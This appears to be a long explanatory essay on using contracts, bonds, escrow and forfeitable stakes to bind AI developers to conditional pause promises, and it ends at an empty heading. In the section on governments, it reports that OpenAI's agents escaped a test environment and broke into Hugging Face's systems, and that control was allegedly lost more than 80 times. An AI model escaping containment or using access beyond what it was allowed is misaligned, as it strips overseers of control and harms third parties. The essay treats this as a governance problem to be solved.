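# Contracts, bonds and forfeitable stakes that bind an AI developer to pause

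## Pause promises and what a forfeitable stake adds

A conditional pause promise is an AI company's commitment to stop some part of its work, such as training a new model, releasing it to customers, or using it in research, if a stated condition arises. The condition is usually that a model has reached some dangerous capability, such as giving real help to people who want to build a biological weapon, before the company has safeguards strong enough to contain it. Frontier developers, the handful of companies that build the most capable models, have published such promises since 2023.

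Most of these promises are in policies that the company wrote, interprets and can amend. Nobody outside the company signed them. Courts in common-law countries such as the United States and England generally enforce a promise only if the other side gave something in exchange, and the public gave nothing for a safety policy. Courts make exceptions, such as for people who reasonably relied on a promise and lost by it, but a general statement of policy is a weak basis for such a claim. A company that changes its mind can therefore publish a new version without owing anyone money, though it may lose reputation or staff.

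One remedy is to turn the promise into a contract and have the company put up something of value, which it loses if it carries on when it should have stopped. Governments already require something similar in some other industries. A mining company, for example, commonly has to post a bond for restoring the land before it may dig. The recent history of pause promises explains why anyone would try this with AI.

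### Anthropic's pledge and its removal

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published the first policy of this type, its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in September 2023. It defined levels of model capability and the safeguards required at each. If Anthropic could not put the safeguards for a level in place before its models reached it, the company would pause development and deployment. Anthropic called this "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate protection. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, eleven other companies later adopted similar frameworks, and lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union built on them.

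The pledge allowed exceptions from the start. In the first version, Anthropic reserved the right to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for instance if a clearly bad actor was scaling up so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. The second version broadened the exceptions considerably. Anthropic could lower its safeguards if any other developer passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protection, in which case it would also press the US government to regulate. That is a realistic possibility in a market with several close competitors, and Williams and Freund conclude that all of the old commitments were conditional in principle.

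Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, released on 24 February 2026, dropped the pause commitment. Anthropic kept some promises that hold whatever its rivals do, chiefly to maintain the protections it already had. It moved more demanding measures, such as security that could stop a foreign state from stealing a model, into a list of recommendations for the whole industry. It also promised to publish a Risk Report every three to six months and a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals that the company says are not hard commitments. Under the old policy, Anthropic started from strong safeguards that it might relax if others lagged. It now starts from weaker safeguards and will strengthen them if others do so or if it has a clear lead.

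Anthropic gave two main reasons. The first is a collective action problem. Risk depends on what all frontier developers do, so a company that pauses alone falls behind, loses its ability to do safety research at the frontier and leaves the lead to less careful firms. The second is that Anthropic had a motive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because crossing it would bring very costly safeguards or even a pause.

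Many people who had taken the pledge at face value were unpersuaded. They argue that if the leadership can rewrite the conditions once they become burdensome, then a pause always depended on whether the leadership thought it was a good idea, and outsiders could learn very little from the published thresholds. Some of these critics say that Anthropic employees had described the policy to them as a way for the company to bind itself. Defenders answer that a first attempt at a new kind of policy was bound to change a great deal, and that its purpose was more to prepare the ground for regulation than to restrain a single firm. Williams and Freund accept the collective action argument and prefer an honest withdrawal to a promise that the company would not have kept, but they also find that Anthropic let people believe the commitment was firmer than it was. They see a loss in the withdrawal too,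 because an actual pause would have been a credible signal that Anthropic thought the danger serious, and a report that admits unacceptable risk while justifying deployment will not have that effect.

If Anthropic had owed another party a large sum for abandoning the pledge, the competitive argument would have been just as strong, but the company would have had to weigh it against the payment or persuade the other party to release it from the obligation. The exit clause would also have been harder to widen, because the other party would have had to agree to the new wording. But a stake makes the incentive problem worse. A developer that loses money if it fails to stop after its model crosses a threshold has even more reason to find that the model falls just short. A stake is therefore of little use if the developer alone decides whether the threshold has been crossed.

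OpenAI is another example. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, recounts that OpenAI amended its safety framework in 2025 so that it could relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. She also reports that OpenAI paused its largest training run for a few weeks in 2026 to tighten security around its model Astra. By her account, outside testers later told the company that they could not determine whether Astra was safe, and it released the model anyway. Companies do pause voluntarily, and at real cost, but each company decides when its own pause ends.

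### The White House Accord

The most prominent collective promise of 2026 is no more legally binding. On 29 September, President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* (2026) noted that other executives at the meeting, including Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon, did not sign.

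The signatories promised to set up four layers of control. Each company is to monitor its models' capabilities and behaviour during training and deployment, watching for cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats and unintended hacking. An internal team is to check that the monitoring works, and an independent external auditor or evaluator is to check it again. An independent board committee is to receive the reports and see that the company fixes any problems. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* (2026) quotes the text at length, including the line that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

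Trump called the Accord "morally binding". According to the National Law Review, it creates no federal requirement, carries no penalties and assigns no agency to supervise compliance. The signatories also did not settle who counts as an independent auditor, what the auditor must test, whether anyone outside the company will see the results, or what a board committee must do on learning of a serious problem. The more basic gap for a pause is that none of the Accord's four layers requires a company to stop. A company could comply fully with the Accord, learn from its auditor that its controls had failed, and continue training while it repaired them.

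### From pausing to pacing

In the autumn of 2026 AI industry leaders began to talk about slowing down, though mostly in words chosen to exclude a pause. In September Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI was now speeding up its own development and that safety work needed time to catch up. He defined pacing as taking adequate time to make models safe, with outside evaluators to confirm it, and said that it "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". His plan had three steps: embedded evaluators with access like that of employees, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed to the first step only. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) concluded that the company had agreed on its own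 to let others watch it, but that any actual slowing still depended on others, including the US government, which would have to waive antitrust rules before competitors could agree on a speed. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that pacing was needed and also promised to take in evaluators.

Two months later, on 18 November, the policy writer Leicht (2026) wrote in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that nobody knows what pacing means or how to put it into operation. He thinks a pause would probably be a blunder, because development would stop and then resume from a worse position, and he prefers a speed that governments can raise or lower. But he expects policymakers to adopt some form of pacing before long, and warns that they will pick a flawed one unless somebody works out definitions and enforcement mechanisms first. The blogger thezvi reports in *AI #196* that OpenAI published figures on how the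 perplexity of its pretraining had improved, and proposed that the industry use this measure for pacing. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) still calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might get there first and because he believes companies can build AI safely. He adds in brackets that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise. This pause promise is purely voluntary, since its condition depends on what Anthropic itself believes.

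The essay proposes a law built on risk assessments, mandatory testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a waiting period before a much more capable model may help to build its successor, and safety standards that rise with capability. Under the last of these an authority could block training or deployment. Anthropic also took some steps of its own, which Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) sets out:

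- It moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November 2026 to January 2027, a delay of at least six weeks, and will wait longer if its security and safety work is not ready. Small-scale research continues.
- For 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research meant to make later models more capable. The period Amodei wants in law is 60 to 90 days.

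According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, Amodei presents these measures as experiments, not permanent commitments, and concedes that self-regulation is not enough because one company that fails to comply could endanger the public.

The delay is hard for outsiders even to observe. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a hostile but careful reading, points out that nobody beyond Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day training begins, and that Anthropic alone judges when the work is done. It also notes that Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in the prospectus for its stock market listing, filed on 26 October. This is the only account of the delay with legal consequences, since a false statement in a prospectus can lead to liability. But that liability is for misleading investors, so Anthropic would owe them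 nothing under that rule merely for changing its plans in good faith afterwards.

Embedded evaluators might close part of this gap. For anyone who wants an enforceable pause, they are the most useful thing to come out of the pacing debate, because a developer will never be penalized for a breach that no outsider can see. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi argues that the companies are letting evaluators in but have not given them the full access they promised, in part to protect their intellectual property.

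People also disagree about whether a single country should want its developers to stop at all. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, written for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, Lifland (2026) calls for pausing AI research and development as soon as possible, then negotiating hard with China, and resuming slowly only if the talks fail. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six or seven months behind and would be 13 or 14 months behind if they could not follow closely on American work. On that estimate, a slowdown in the United States would also slow China and would reduce the American lead by less than people assume. Fear of being overtaken is the standard reason for writing an exit clause into a contract, so if that fear is exaggerated, a developer can accept a narrower clause. This reasoning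 does not help a developer worried about a domestic rival.

### Contract, breach and stake

A contract is an exchange of promises that a court will enforce. Suppose a builder is renovating a house that shares a wall with the house next door. The neighbour lets him put scaffolding in her garden. In return, he promises that if a crack in the shared wall grows wider than two millimetres, he will stop drilling until an engineer has made the wall safe. Halfway through the job, the crack reaches three millimetres. Stopping would cost the builder $4,000 in idle wages and late delivery.

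If he keeps drilling, he breaches the contract by failing to do what it requires. The ordinary remedy is damages, a sum meant to leave the neighbour as well off as if he had kept his word. She has to bring the claim and prove both the breach and her loss. If repairing her plaster costs $1,000, the builder comes out $3,000 ahead by breaking his promise, even if she wins. Lawyers and economists call it efficient breach when paying damages is cheaper than keeping the promise.

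Now suppose that before work began the builder had given a lawyer $10,000 to hold in escrow, which means that a neutral party keeps the money and releases it only on written instructions. Here, the lawyer pays the neighbour if a named surveyor certifies that drilling continued past the limit, and otherwise returns the money to the builder when the job is finished. Losing the money this way is called forfeiture. Drilling on would still save the builder $4,000, but it would now cost him $10,000, so he stops unless he thinks the surveyor is unlikely to notice. The neighbour also does not have to chase him for payment, and she is paid even if he has no money left by then.

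The builder could also have avoided tying up cash by buying a performance bond. A third party, the surety, promises to pay up to a fixed sum if he does not perform, charges him a fee, and may recover from him whatever it pays out. Alternatively, he and the neighbour could have written the $10,000 into the contract as liquidated damages, a sum agreed in advance as the payment due on breach. But common-law courts apply a penalty rule, under which they will not enforce an agreed sum that is out of proportion to the loss or interest it protects. The builder would argue that $10,000 is out of proportion to $1,000 of plaster, and the neighbour would answer that the interest she was protecting was the wall.

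A pause covenant is an AI developer's contractual promise to stop specified training, deployment or research when a stated condition, called the trigger, is met. The enforcing party, which might be a government, a customer, an investor, a rival or a trustee, can hold the developer to that promise. The stake is anything of value that the developer or its owners will lose if the developer breaks the promise, such as cash, a bond or shares in the company.

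In some respects, a stake would work less well for an AI developer than for the builder. Drilling is loud, which makes it easier to notice than a training run. The builder endangers one neighbour who has good reason to complain, while the harm from a dangerous model would fall mostly on people who have no contract with its developer. And $10,000 is a lot to a builder, but it would take a far larger sum to trouble a frontier developer.

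As of early December 2026, no frontier developer appears to have posted a bond or placed assets in escrow to back a promise to pause. The RSP never had money behind it, and neither the Accord nor Anthropic's new waiting period does. Developers do sign contracts with governments, but for other purposes. Amodei prefers a statute, which has the great advantage that it would also bind his competitors and so directly address the collective action problem. A contract can bind only those who sign it, but one willing developer and one counterparty can make one without an act of Congress.

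## Choosing who can enforce the promise

The value of a pause covenant depends heavily on who can enforce it. The enforcer must give the developer something in return for the promise, though not something of equal value, since courts rarely ask whether a bargain was a good one. The enforcer also needs enough information to notice a breach and must be willing to act on it, perhaps years after the signing and under different management. An agreed payment for breach is easier to defend under the penalty rule if the breach would harm the enforcer.

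| Enforcing party | What it gives in return | What it can see | What it loses from a breach | Would it enforce? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government | Approval of a transaction, a permit or money | What it can demand by contract or subpoena | Public safety | Sometimes, but it also wants the jobs and taxes |
| Customer | Fees | The product it uses | Little, unless an incident reaches it | Rarely, since a pause interrupts its own service |
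| Investor | Capital | Financial reports, sometimes board papers | Often nothing, and it may gain | Mainly where payment is automatic |
| Rival developer | The same promise | Released models and industry rumour | Its place in the race | Yes, but antitrust law may forbid the agreement |
| Independent trustee | A nominal sum or its services | Whatever the contract provides | Nothing of its own | Yes, if it has a duty to act and the means |

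### Governments

In October 2025 OpenAI made two agreements with state governments that come closer to a pause covenant than anything else a frontier developer is known to have signed. OpenAI began as a nonprofit and wanted to turn its business arm into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors may pursue a stated public purpose alongside profit. The attorneys general of California and Delaware supervise charities and could have challenged the plan in court. They let it go ahead in return for commitments. California put its terms into a contract, the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025). Delaware used a Statement of No Objection, and the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists the commitments behind it. The safety duties are much the same in both:

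- On safety and security issues, the corporation's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. They may not consider the financial interests of shareholders.
- The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the nonprofit, and its chair may not be a director of the corporation.
- The committee can require safety measures, up to halting the release of a model, even where OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit release.

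The California memorandum also requires the corporation to sign a separate contract that gives the committee an effective right of approval over its safety-related actions.

These terms give a committee the power to stop a release, but they name no condition under which anyone must stop. They are firmer than a company policy in that the California memorandum ends only if both parties agree in writing, so OpenAI cannot withdraw from it alone, whereas Anthropic could and did withdraw from its pause pledge. Disputes go to the Superior Court in San Francisco. But the memorandum has no penalty clause, liquidated damages or stake. If OpenAI broke it, California would have to ask a judge for an order or prove a loss, and it is hard to put a dollar figure on the harm from a director improperly considering profits. California has also already given what it had to offer by not objecting to the restructuring,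 which went through.

The information rights are limited, because no clause specifically requires OpenAI to report a safety incident or a dangerous capability. Senior managers must be available to meet the attorney general's office quarterly, and members of one of the nonprofit's board committees must be available twice a year. OpenAI must also give 21 days' notice before the nonprofit consents to certain changes, such as a new controlling owner, a new mission or a headquarters outside California. The attorney general may hire experts to review those notices at the nonprofit's expense, within reasonable costs, and this term is worth copying.

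In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. California sued OpenAI on 16 November. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and that it answered subpoenas mostly with public material and redacted messages. OpenAI's spokesman told the Associated Press that the company had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to understand the problem (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). No court has ruled on the allegations.

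According to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), the state's two claims are for unfair competition and public nuisance, not breach of the memorandum. California wants a court order, the surrender of any profits from the alleged misconduct, and civil penalties of $2,500 per violation for each defendant. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation, the penalties for the two named defendants would total $400,000. The state may well count violations in a way that produces a much larger total, but nobody can know it in advance. A contract with a duty to report incidents and an agreed payment would have given California both the information and the sum without a long argument.

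Governments also have reasons not to enforce. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that California attracted $366 billion of AI-related venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the money helped turn a state budget deficit into a surplus. The memorandum lists OpenAI's promise to keep its headquarters in California alongside its safety duties. California sued anyway, so these interests are not decisive, but others cannot force the state to act. The Economic Security Project, a member of a coalition that monitors OpenAI, has publicly urged the attorney general to revisit the agreement and check compliance, but it cannot enforce the contract itself because it is not a party to it.

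### What CFIUS adds

The federal government has a more developed model in the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of agencies led by the Treasury that reviews foreign investments for national security risks. CFIUS often approves a deal only if the companies sign a mitigation agreement, which might require them to keep certain data in the country or bar the foreign owner from certain sites. A former CFIUS staff member explains in Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* that such an agreement must by law be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable. He adds that a government lawyer would strike words like "believe" and "should" from a draft, because nobody can prove a company broke a promise containing them.

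Mitigation agreements with the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) commonly require the companies to pay for an outside monitor or auditor whom the government approves. Under a rule that took effect in December 2024, the committee can also require the parties to any mitigation agreement to give it whatever information it needs to check compliance (Davis Polk, *Treasury finalizes rule expanding CFIUS monitoring and enforcement authority*, 2024).

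The financial terms are even more useful as a precedent. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2022), a mitigation agreement may provide for liquidated damages, which the committee sets by reasonably assessing the harm to national security that a breach could cause. Federal regulations therefore already allow a government to put an agreed price on a harm that has no market value. The committee can also impose penalties. The same 2018-era provisions capped the penalty for breaking an agreement at $250,000 or the value of the transaction, whichever was greater. Thompson Hine's *CFIUS issues final rule enhancing enforcement and penalty regulations* (2024) reports that the new rule raised the fixed figure to $5 million. A large acquisition is worth more than either fixed figure, so the value of the transaction determines the cap.

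The consultancy Alvarez & Marsal (2025) lists further remedies: a mandatory plan to repair the violation, five years of compulsory filings for future deals, a court injunction, and withdrawal of the "safe harbor" that protects an approved deal from a new review. The California memorandum lacks this last remedy. Because CFIUS can withdraw the safe harbor, it keeps its leverage over the companies after the deal closes.

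The committee has used that leverage sparingly. It issued four penalties for breached agreements in 2023, twice as many as in its previous history of nearly fifty years, according to a Treasury statement cited by the conference organiser ACI. In 2024 it disclosed a $60 million penalty against the telephone company T-Mobile for failing to prevent unauthorised access to sensitive data and to report some of that access promptly. By early 2025 it had used only monetary penalties, according to Alvarez & Marsal. Most mitigation agreements are confidential, so outsiders cannot tell how many breaches it did not penalise.

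CFIUS can demand a pause only where a foreign investment is involved. To have the same leverage over a domestic developer, a government needs something else it can grant and withdraw, such as a permit, a contract or a subsidy.

### Customers

A customer gives something in return for the developer's promise by paying for the service, but it usually wants the service to continue. A typical service-level agreement promises that a system will be available for, say, 99.9 percent of each month. That allows about 43 minutes of downtime in 30 days, and the customer receives credits against its bill if the supplier exceeds that limit. Such an agreement would therefore penalize a developer for taking a dangerous model offline for a week.

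Some newer contracts provide for a pause. The law firm Morgan Lewis' *Contracts for AI Agent Development and Implementation (Part 2)* describes "kill-switch" rights, which let a customer immediately suspend an AI agent that behaves unpredictably, even if the supplier disagrees. Other terms may require the supplier to pause or retrain a model that produces harmful or biased results, even when the system is still technically available. A bank whose agent starts making unlawful lending decisions has good reason to use such a clause.

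These clauses protect one customer from one product, but the developer can still sell the same model to others, use it in its own research or train a more capable one. A customer also cannot see the developer's training runs or internal tests, where the attack on Hugging Face began. If the developer breaks a promise to stop training, the customer may even benefit by getting a better model sooner. No publicly known customer contract appears to require a developer to stop training when a model becomes dangerous.

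The developer's customer contracts should excuse downtime caused by a pause under the covenant. Otherwise the developer will owe service credits for keeping its promise, and large customers may sue.

### Investors

Investors already use a contract that makes a company pay for missing a public-interest target. A sustainability-linked bond is a loan whose interest rate rises for the rest of its life if the borrower misses a stated goal, usually an environmental one. The borrower can spend the money on anything, whereas money raised through a green bond must pay for environmental projects.

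Enel, the Italian electricity company, issued the first such bond in 2019 and became one of the largest issuers. In a group of later bonds, it promised to cut its direct emissions to 148 grams of carbon dioxide equivalent per kilowatt-hour by 2023. It reported 160 grams and attributed the miss largely to emergency measures that kept Italian coal plants running during the gas crisis. The interest rate on roughly €10 billion of debt then rose by 0.25 percentage points, adding about €25 million a year in interest. That was around 0.4 percent of Enel's 2023 ordinary net income of about €6.5 billion.

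The mechanism worked well. Enel published a number, an outside firm checked it, and the payments rose regardless of Enel's explanation, without any bondholder having to sue or prove a loss. A pause covenant should work the same way if its trigger can be made equally clear. The penalty, however, was weak. A developer with $10 billion of bonds on the same terms would pay $25 million a year for ignoring its trigger, which is very little compared with the value of staying ahead of a rival.

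Bondholders are also an odd choice to enforce a public goal, because they earn more when the borrower misses it. They have no reason to prevent that unless it threatens repayment. Shareholders lose money if the company pauses or forfeits a stake, so they would press for the covenant to be dropped. An investor is a credible enforcer only if it has some reason beyond its return to care about the goal, as a foundation or a public pension fund might.

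### Whether a Delaware board may sign

A pause covenant takes a decision away from the directors in advance, and it is unclear whether they may give it up. The question arises mostly under Delaware law, which governs both OpenAI and Anthropic. Section 141(a) of Delaware's corporation law puts the board in charge of managing the company, unless the statute or the company's charter provides otherwise.

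The leading dispute concerned Moelis & Company, an investment bank. When it went public in 2014, it agreed with its founder, Ken Moelis, that the board would need his written approval for 18 categories of decision. A pension fund that owned shares challenged the agreement, and in February 2024 the Delaware Court of Chancery struck down most of it because such a broad veto left the board unable to manage the company. The judge distinguished such internal governance arrangements from ordinary commercial contracts, which routinely restrict companies. For instance, a bank that lends to a company may forbid it to sell its main business.

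The legislature responded within months with Section 122(18), in force since August 2024. The section lets a corporation promise current or prospective shareholders by contract that it will not take specified actions, or will take them only with someone else's consent. The board must obtain some minimum consideration in return, and the contract may not do anything the charter could not lawfully do. In January 2026 the Delaware Supreme Court reversed the Moelis decision because the pension fund had sued too late. The court did not decide whether the agreement had been valid under the older law, but the statute has made that question much less important.

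A board can therefore probably sign a well-drafted pause covenant. If the enforcing party is a government or a customer, the covenant looks like a commercial contract, as long as it restricts particular activities without handing over general control of the company. An investor, or a trustee that buys a single share, can also rely on section 122(18). The safest course is to put the main terms in the charter too, as OpenAI did with the rule that its directors consider only the mission on safety issues. Directors still owe the company care and loyalty when they sign, so they should record why the promise was worth making and why losing the stake would not ruin the company.

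### Rival developers

A rival can offer the one thing that answers the collective action problem, which is to stop as well. The most detailed plan for this comes from Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, published by GovAI in 2023. It has five steps:

1. Developers, or outside testers, evaluate frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training it, stops developing and deploying similar models, restricts access to similar models already in use, and does not publish related research.
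3. Other developers learn of the failure and pause their own work on similar models.
4. The developer contains and analyses the model and puts safeguards in place.
5. Work resumes once the models meet stated safety thresholds.

Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of their pausing scheme. One relies on public pressure alone, and another on a law that requires every developer to test and pause. The other two use contracts. Developers could agree with each other to pause under certain conditions, or they could each hire the same auditor, agree to stop if any model fails that auditor's tests, and give the auditor the right to notify the other developers. A developer that broke a binding promise could be liable, but the scheme includes no stake, and by default nobody monitors compliance. They suggest monitoring it through whistleblower programmes, or by giving an outside body the right to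 read documents and interview staff.

Under the collective pause, a developer has less reason to find that its model falls just short of the trigger than it would under a covenant that bound it alone. Its rivals must stop too, so it loses much less of its lead by reporting honestly. But one company's result can also halt everyone's work, so each participant will worry about careless or strategic alarms from the others.

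A rival developer has more reason to enforce the promise than any other candidate. It knows the technology and loses ground directly if it keeps its own promise while another developer cheats. But it would also gain from a weak claim that tied up a competitor in court. Another danger is that all the participants might come to regret the agreement and quietly excuse one another. If only they could enforce it, the public would have no say.

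### Antitrust and restraint of trade

Antitrust law exists to prevent agreements among competitors to do less. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US statute, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. The law firm Holland & Knight explains that a court could treat a pacing agreement as an output restriction, a deal to limit the quantity, quality or pace of production. If the court sees no purpose beyond the restriction itself, the agreement is illegal per se, which means the judge does not weigh its benefits. If the restriction is part of a legitimate joint project, the court applies the rule of reason and compares the benefits with the harm to competition.

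Safety is a fairly weak defence to an antitrust claim. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids led to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether they were right, because the Sherman Act rests on the assumption that competition serves the public. Developers who stop a dangerous training run could fairly say that their case is different because the engineers were protecting their fees, but the developers would still be asking a court to accept the same kind of argument.

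An agreement that violates antitrust law can lead to fines, and a company harmed by it can sue for three times its loss. A court also will not order a company to carry out a restriction that antitrust law forbids, so a developer that broke a collective covenant could contest the claim on its stake by arguing that the covenant was illegal from the start.

Routing the agreement through one auditor reduces the antitrust risk, as Alaga and Schuett point out, because the developers need not deal with each other or exchange commercial secrets. But courts can still infer an agreement among competitors from separate contracts with the same middleman, particularly if each company signed only because the others would. A clause that binds a developer only while its rivals are also bound is commercially attractive, but it could support that inference. A court would take a very different view of a promise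 to invest jointly in safety research, with each company setting its own timetable, according to Holland & Knight, though such a promise would not commit the companies to pause.

Existing antitrust exemptions help only in part. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act guarantees that joint research ventures are judged under the rule of reason, and limits claims to actual losses if the participants notify the government. But it generally does not protect a promise to restrict research outside the venture, and a pause is mostly such a promise. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, lists an agreed pause among the useful forms of cooperation and proposes guidance from the antitrust agencies and new legislation modelled on the exemptions for joint research and information sharing. The agencies' general guidelines on cooperation between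 competitors, issued in 2000, lapsed in 2024. Developers can already describe a plan to the Justice Department and ask whether it would sue. But a favourable answer does not bind private plaintiffs or state attorneys general, so developers would need a statute to protect them from those suits.

The related common-law doctrine of restraint of trade can apply whoever enforces the covenant, not just when a rival does. English courts enforce a promise not to carry on a business only if it is reasonable for the parties and for the public. A California statute on its face voids every contract restraining someone from a lawful business, but the state's Supreme Court held in *Ixchel v. Biogen* (2020) that contracts between businesses must instead pass a test of reasonableness. A covenant should have a good chance under either test if it stops a defined activity because of a stated danger and ends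 when an independent tester confirms a fix. An indefinite ban on training would be much harder to defend.

### Independent trustees

A trustee holds rights for the benefit of other people, here the public, and has a legal duty to look after them. It could be a charity set up for the purpose or a professional trust company. Either can promise its services in return for the covenant, though English law also enforces a promise made in a formal deed when nothing is given in return. The trustee does not sell AI products or compete to develop them. If the trust is charitable and the trustee neglects its duty, the attorney general can usually take it to court, which gives the public an indirect way to press for enforcement.

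OpenAI's nonprofit is the closest existing example, since it holds its safety powers for the benefit of humanity and not for investors. *Update* (2026), by the campaign group Not For Private Gain, reports evidence that the nonprofit has used these powers. Zico Kolter, who chairs the Safety and Security Committee, testified in the lawsuit between Elon Musk and Sam Altman that the committee had twice formally requested a delay to a model, and that the company had not resisted. The public does not know which models these were or what the committee had found.

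The same review shows how a trustee can have strong formal powers but little capacity to use them. The committee consists of part-time board members, and the group found no public sign that it has its own staff. As of September 2026, all but one of the nonprofit's directors were also directors of the corporation, although the agreements with the states required a second independent director by late October. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the committee learned of the earlier escapes before the attack on Hugging Face. The nonprofit also owns shares in the corporation worth close to $200 billion, so it could lose more money from a long pause than almost anyone else.

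A trustee for a pause covenant should own no shares in the developer and share no directors with it. The trustee needs its own technical staff or the right to hire them at the developer's expense, with the developer paying in advance so that a dispute cannot interrupt funding. Outside evaluators should report directly to the trustee, and the contract should oblige it to act once they certify a breach. Even with these safeguards, the trustee could recover little in ordinary damages, because it loses nothing when a developer trains a dangerous model. The covenant would therefore depend almost entirely on the forfeitable stake.

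## Defining the pause, the trigger and the breach

Even a well-funded trustee could do little to enforce a promise such as "we will pause if the model is unsafe". A judge would have to decide how much danger counts as unsafe, and whether pausing means shutting down a training run or only postponing a release. On each question, the developer could plausibly argue for an answer that let it carry on. A usable covenant specifies which activities stop, what starts the duty, how long it lasts, what ends it, what counts as a breach, whether the developer gets time to put a breach right, and who decides disputes.

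### Which activities stop

A ban on releasing a model is the easiest to observe, and it protects the public from customers who would misuse the model. But it doesn't prevent a model from escaping the developer's own systems, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026, so the covenant must also restrict internal use to address that risk. A ban on automated research would stop a dangerous model from helping to build its successor, but it is hard to draft because it would have to distinguish research from the ordinary coding that engineers do with the same models.

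Training is easier to define, because a developer can measure the computing power it uses. The usual unit is the operation, a single addition or multiplication. California's 2025 law on frontier AI applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting later fine-tuning as well as the original run. Microsoft and OpenAI have also put compute limits in a private contract. The new terms that Microsoft (2025) announced set thresholds for any models it builds with OpenAI's technology in pursuit of artificial general intelligence (AGI). Microsoft disclosed only that the thresholds were much larger than the systems then used to train leading models.

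A fixed limit on computing power becomes outdated as training methods improve. If the computing power needed for a given capability halves every year, then after three years a training run of 10^26 operations will produce a model that would have taken 8 × 10^26 operations when the parties signed. The limit in a covenant that lasts several years should therefore decrease on a set schedule.

### What starts the duty

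The Carnegie Endowment published a primer on conditional pause promises, which it calls if-then commitments. Its main example is a model that could guide a novice through making a chemical or biological weapon. Testers can't run the most accurate test, which would be to ask novices to make such a weapon. A laboratory study with a harmless microbe comes close to that test but is slow and expensive. Most testers instead ask the model questions about biology or chemistry, which is quick, but answering them is much easier than the real task. A model that fails such a test is probably not dangerous, but passing doesn't show that a model is dangerous.

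A covenant that relies on quick tests will therefore stop some harmless models. The Carnegie Endowment treats this as a reasonable buffer, since the developer then acts when the capability is near, before it is plainly present. A model may also seem incapable in tests because the testers prompted it badly or gave it too few tools, or seem capable because it memorised similar problems during training.

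The parties can write the trigger as a measurement, such as a test score, or as a judgement, such as "a serious risk of catastrophic misuse". Other industries have tried both. Reuters' *OpenAI's AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract* draws a comparison with catastrophe bonds, whose investors lose money if a disaster strikes. Early bonds had opaque terms, and after a 2008 hurricane a reinsurer and its bondholders fought over what the bond covered for five years, ten times the length of a six-month pause. Newer bonds use triggers such as the wind speed at a stated place.

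Measurable triggers lead to fewer disputes, but they can miss the event that everyone had in mind. Hurricane Beryl did great damage in Jamaica in July 2024, yet the country's $150 million catastrophe bond paid nothing because the air pressure in the storm had not fallen low enough. An AI developer can also avoid a trigger deliberately, by training a model to score just below the threshold or by stopping a training run just short of the size that would activate it.

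Drug company mergers offer a way to combine expert judgement with a trigger that a court can easily check. The buyer often promises an extra payment if the US Food and Drug Administration approves a drug by a certain date. The regulator exercises a great deal of judgement, but a court only has to check whether it approved the drug in time. A pause covenant can likewise make the duty to pause depend on an evaluator's written report, so that no court has to decide how dangerous the model is.

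Whoever controls the timing of a trigger can still delay it to avoid an obligation. When Bristol Myers Squibb bought Celgene in 2019, it promised Celgene's shareholders another $9 a share if regulators approved three drugs by set dates. One approval came five weeks late, and the holders lost about $6.4 billion. Their trustee sued, alleging that the company had moved too slowly on the application, which the company denied. An AI developer could similarly delay handing over a model for testing, so the covenant needs a testing timetable.

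### The AGI clause

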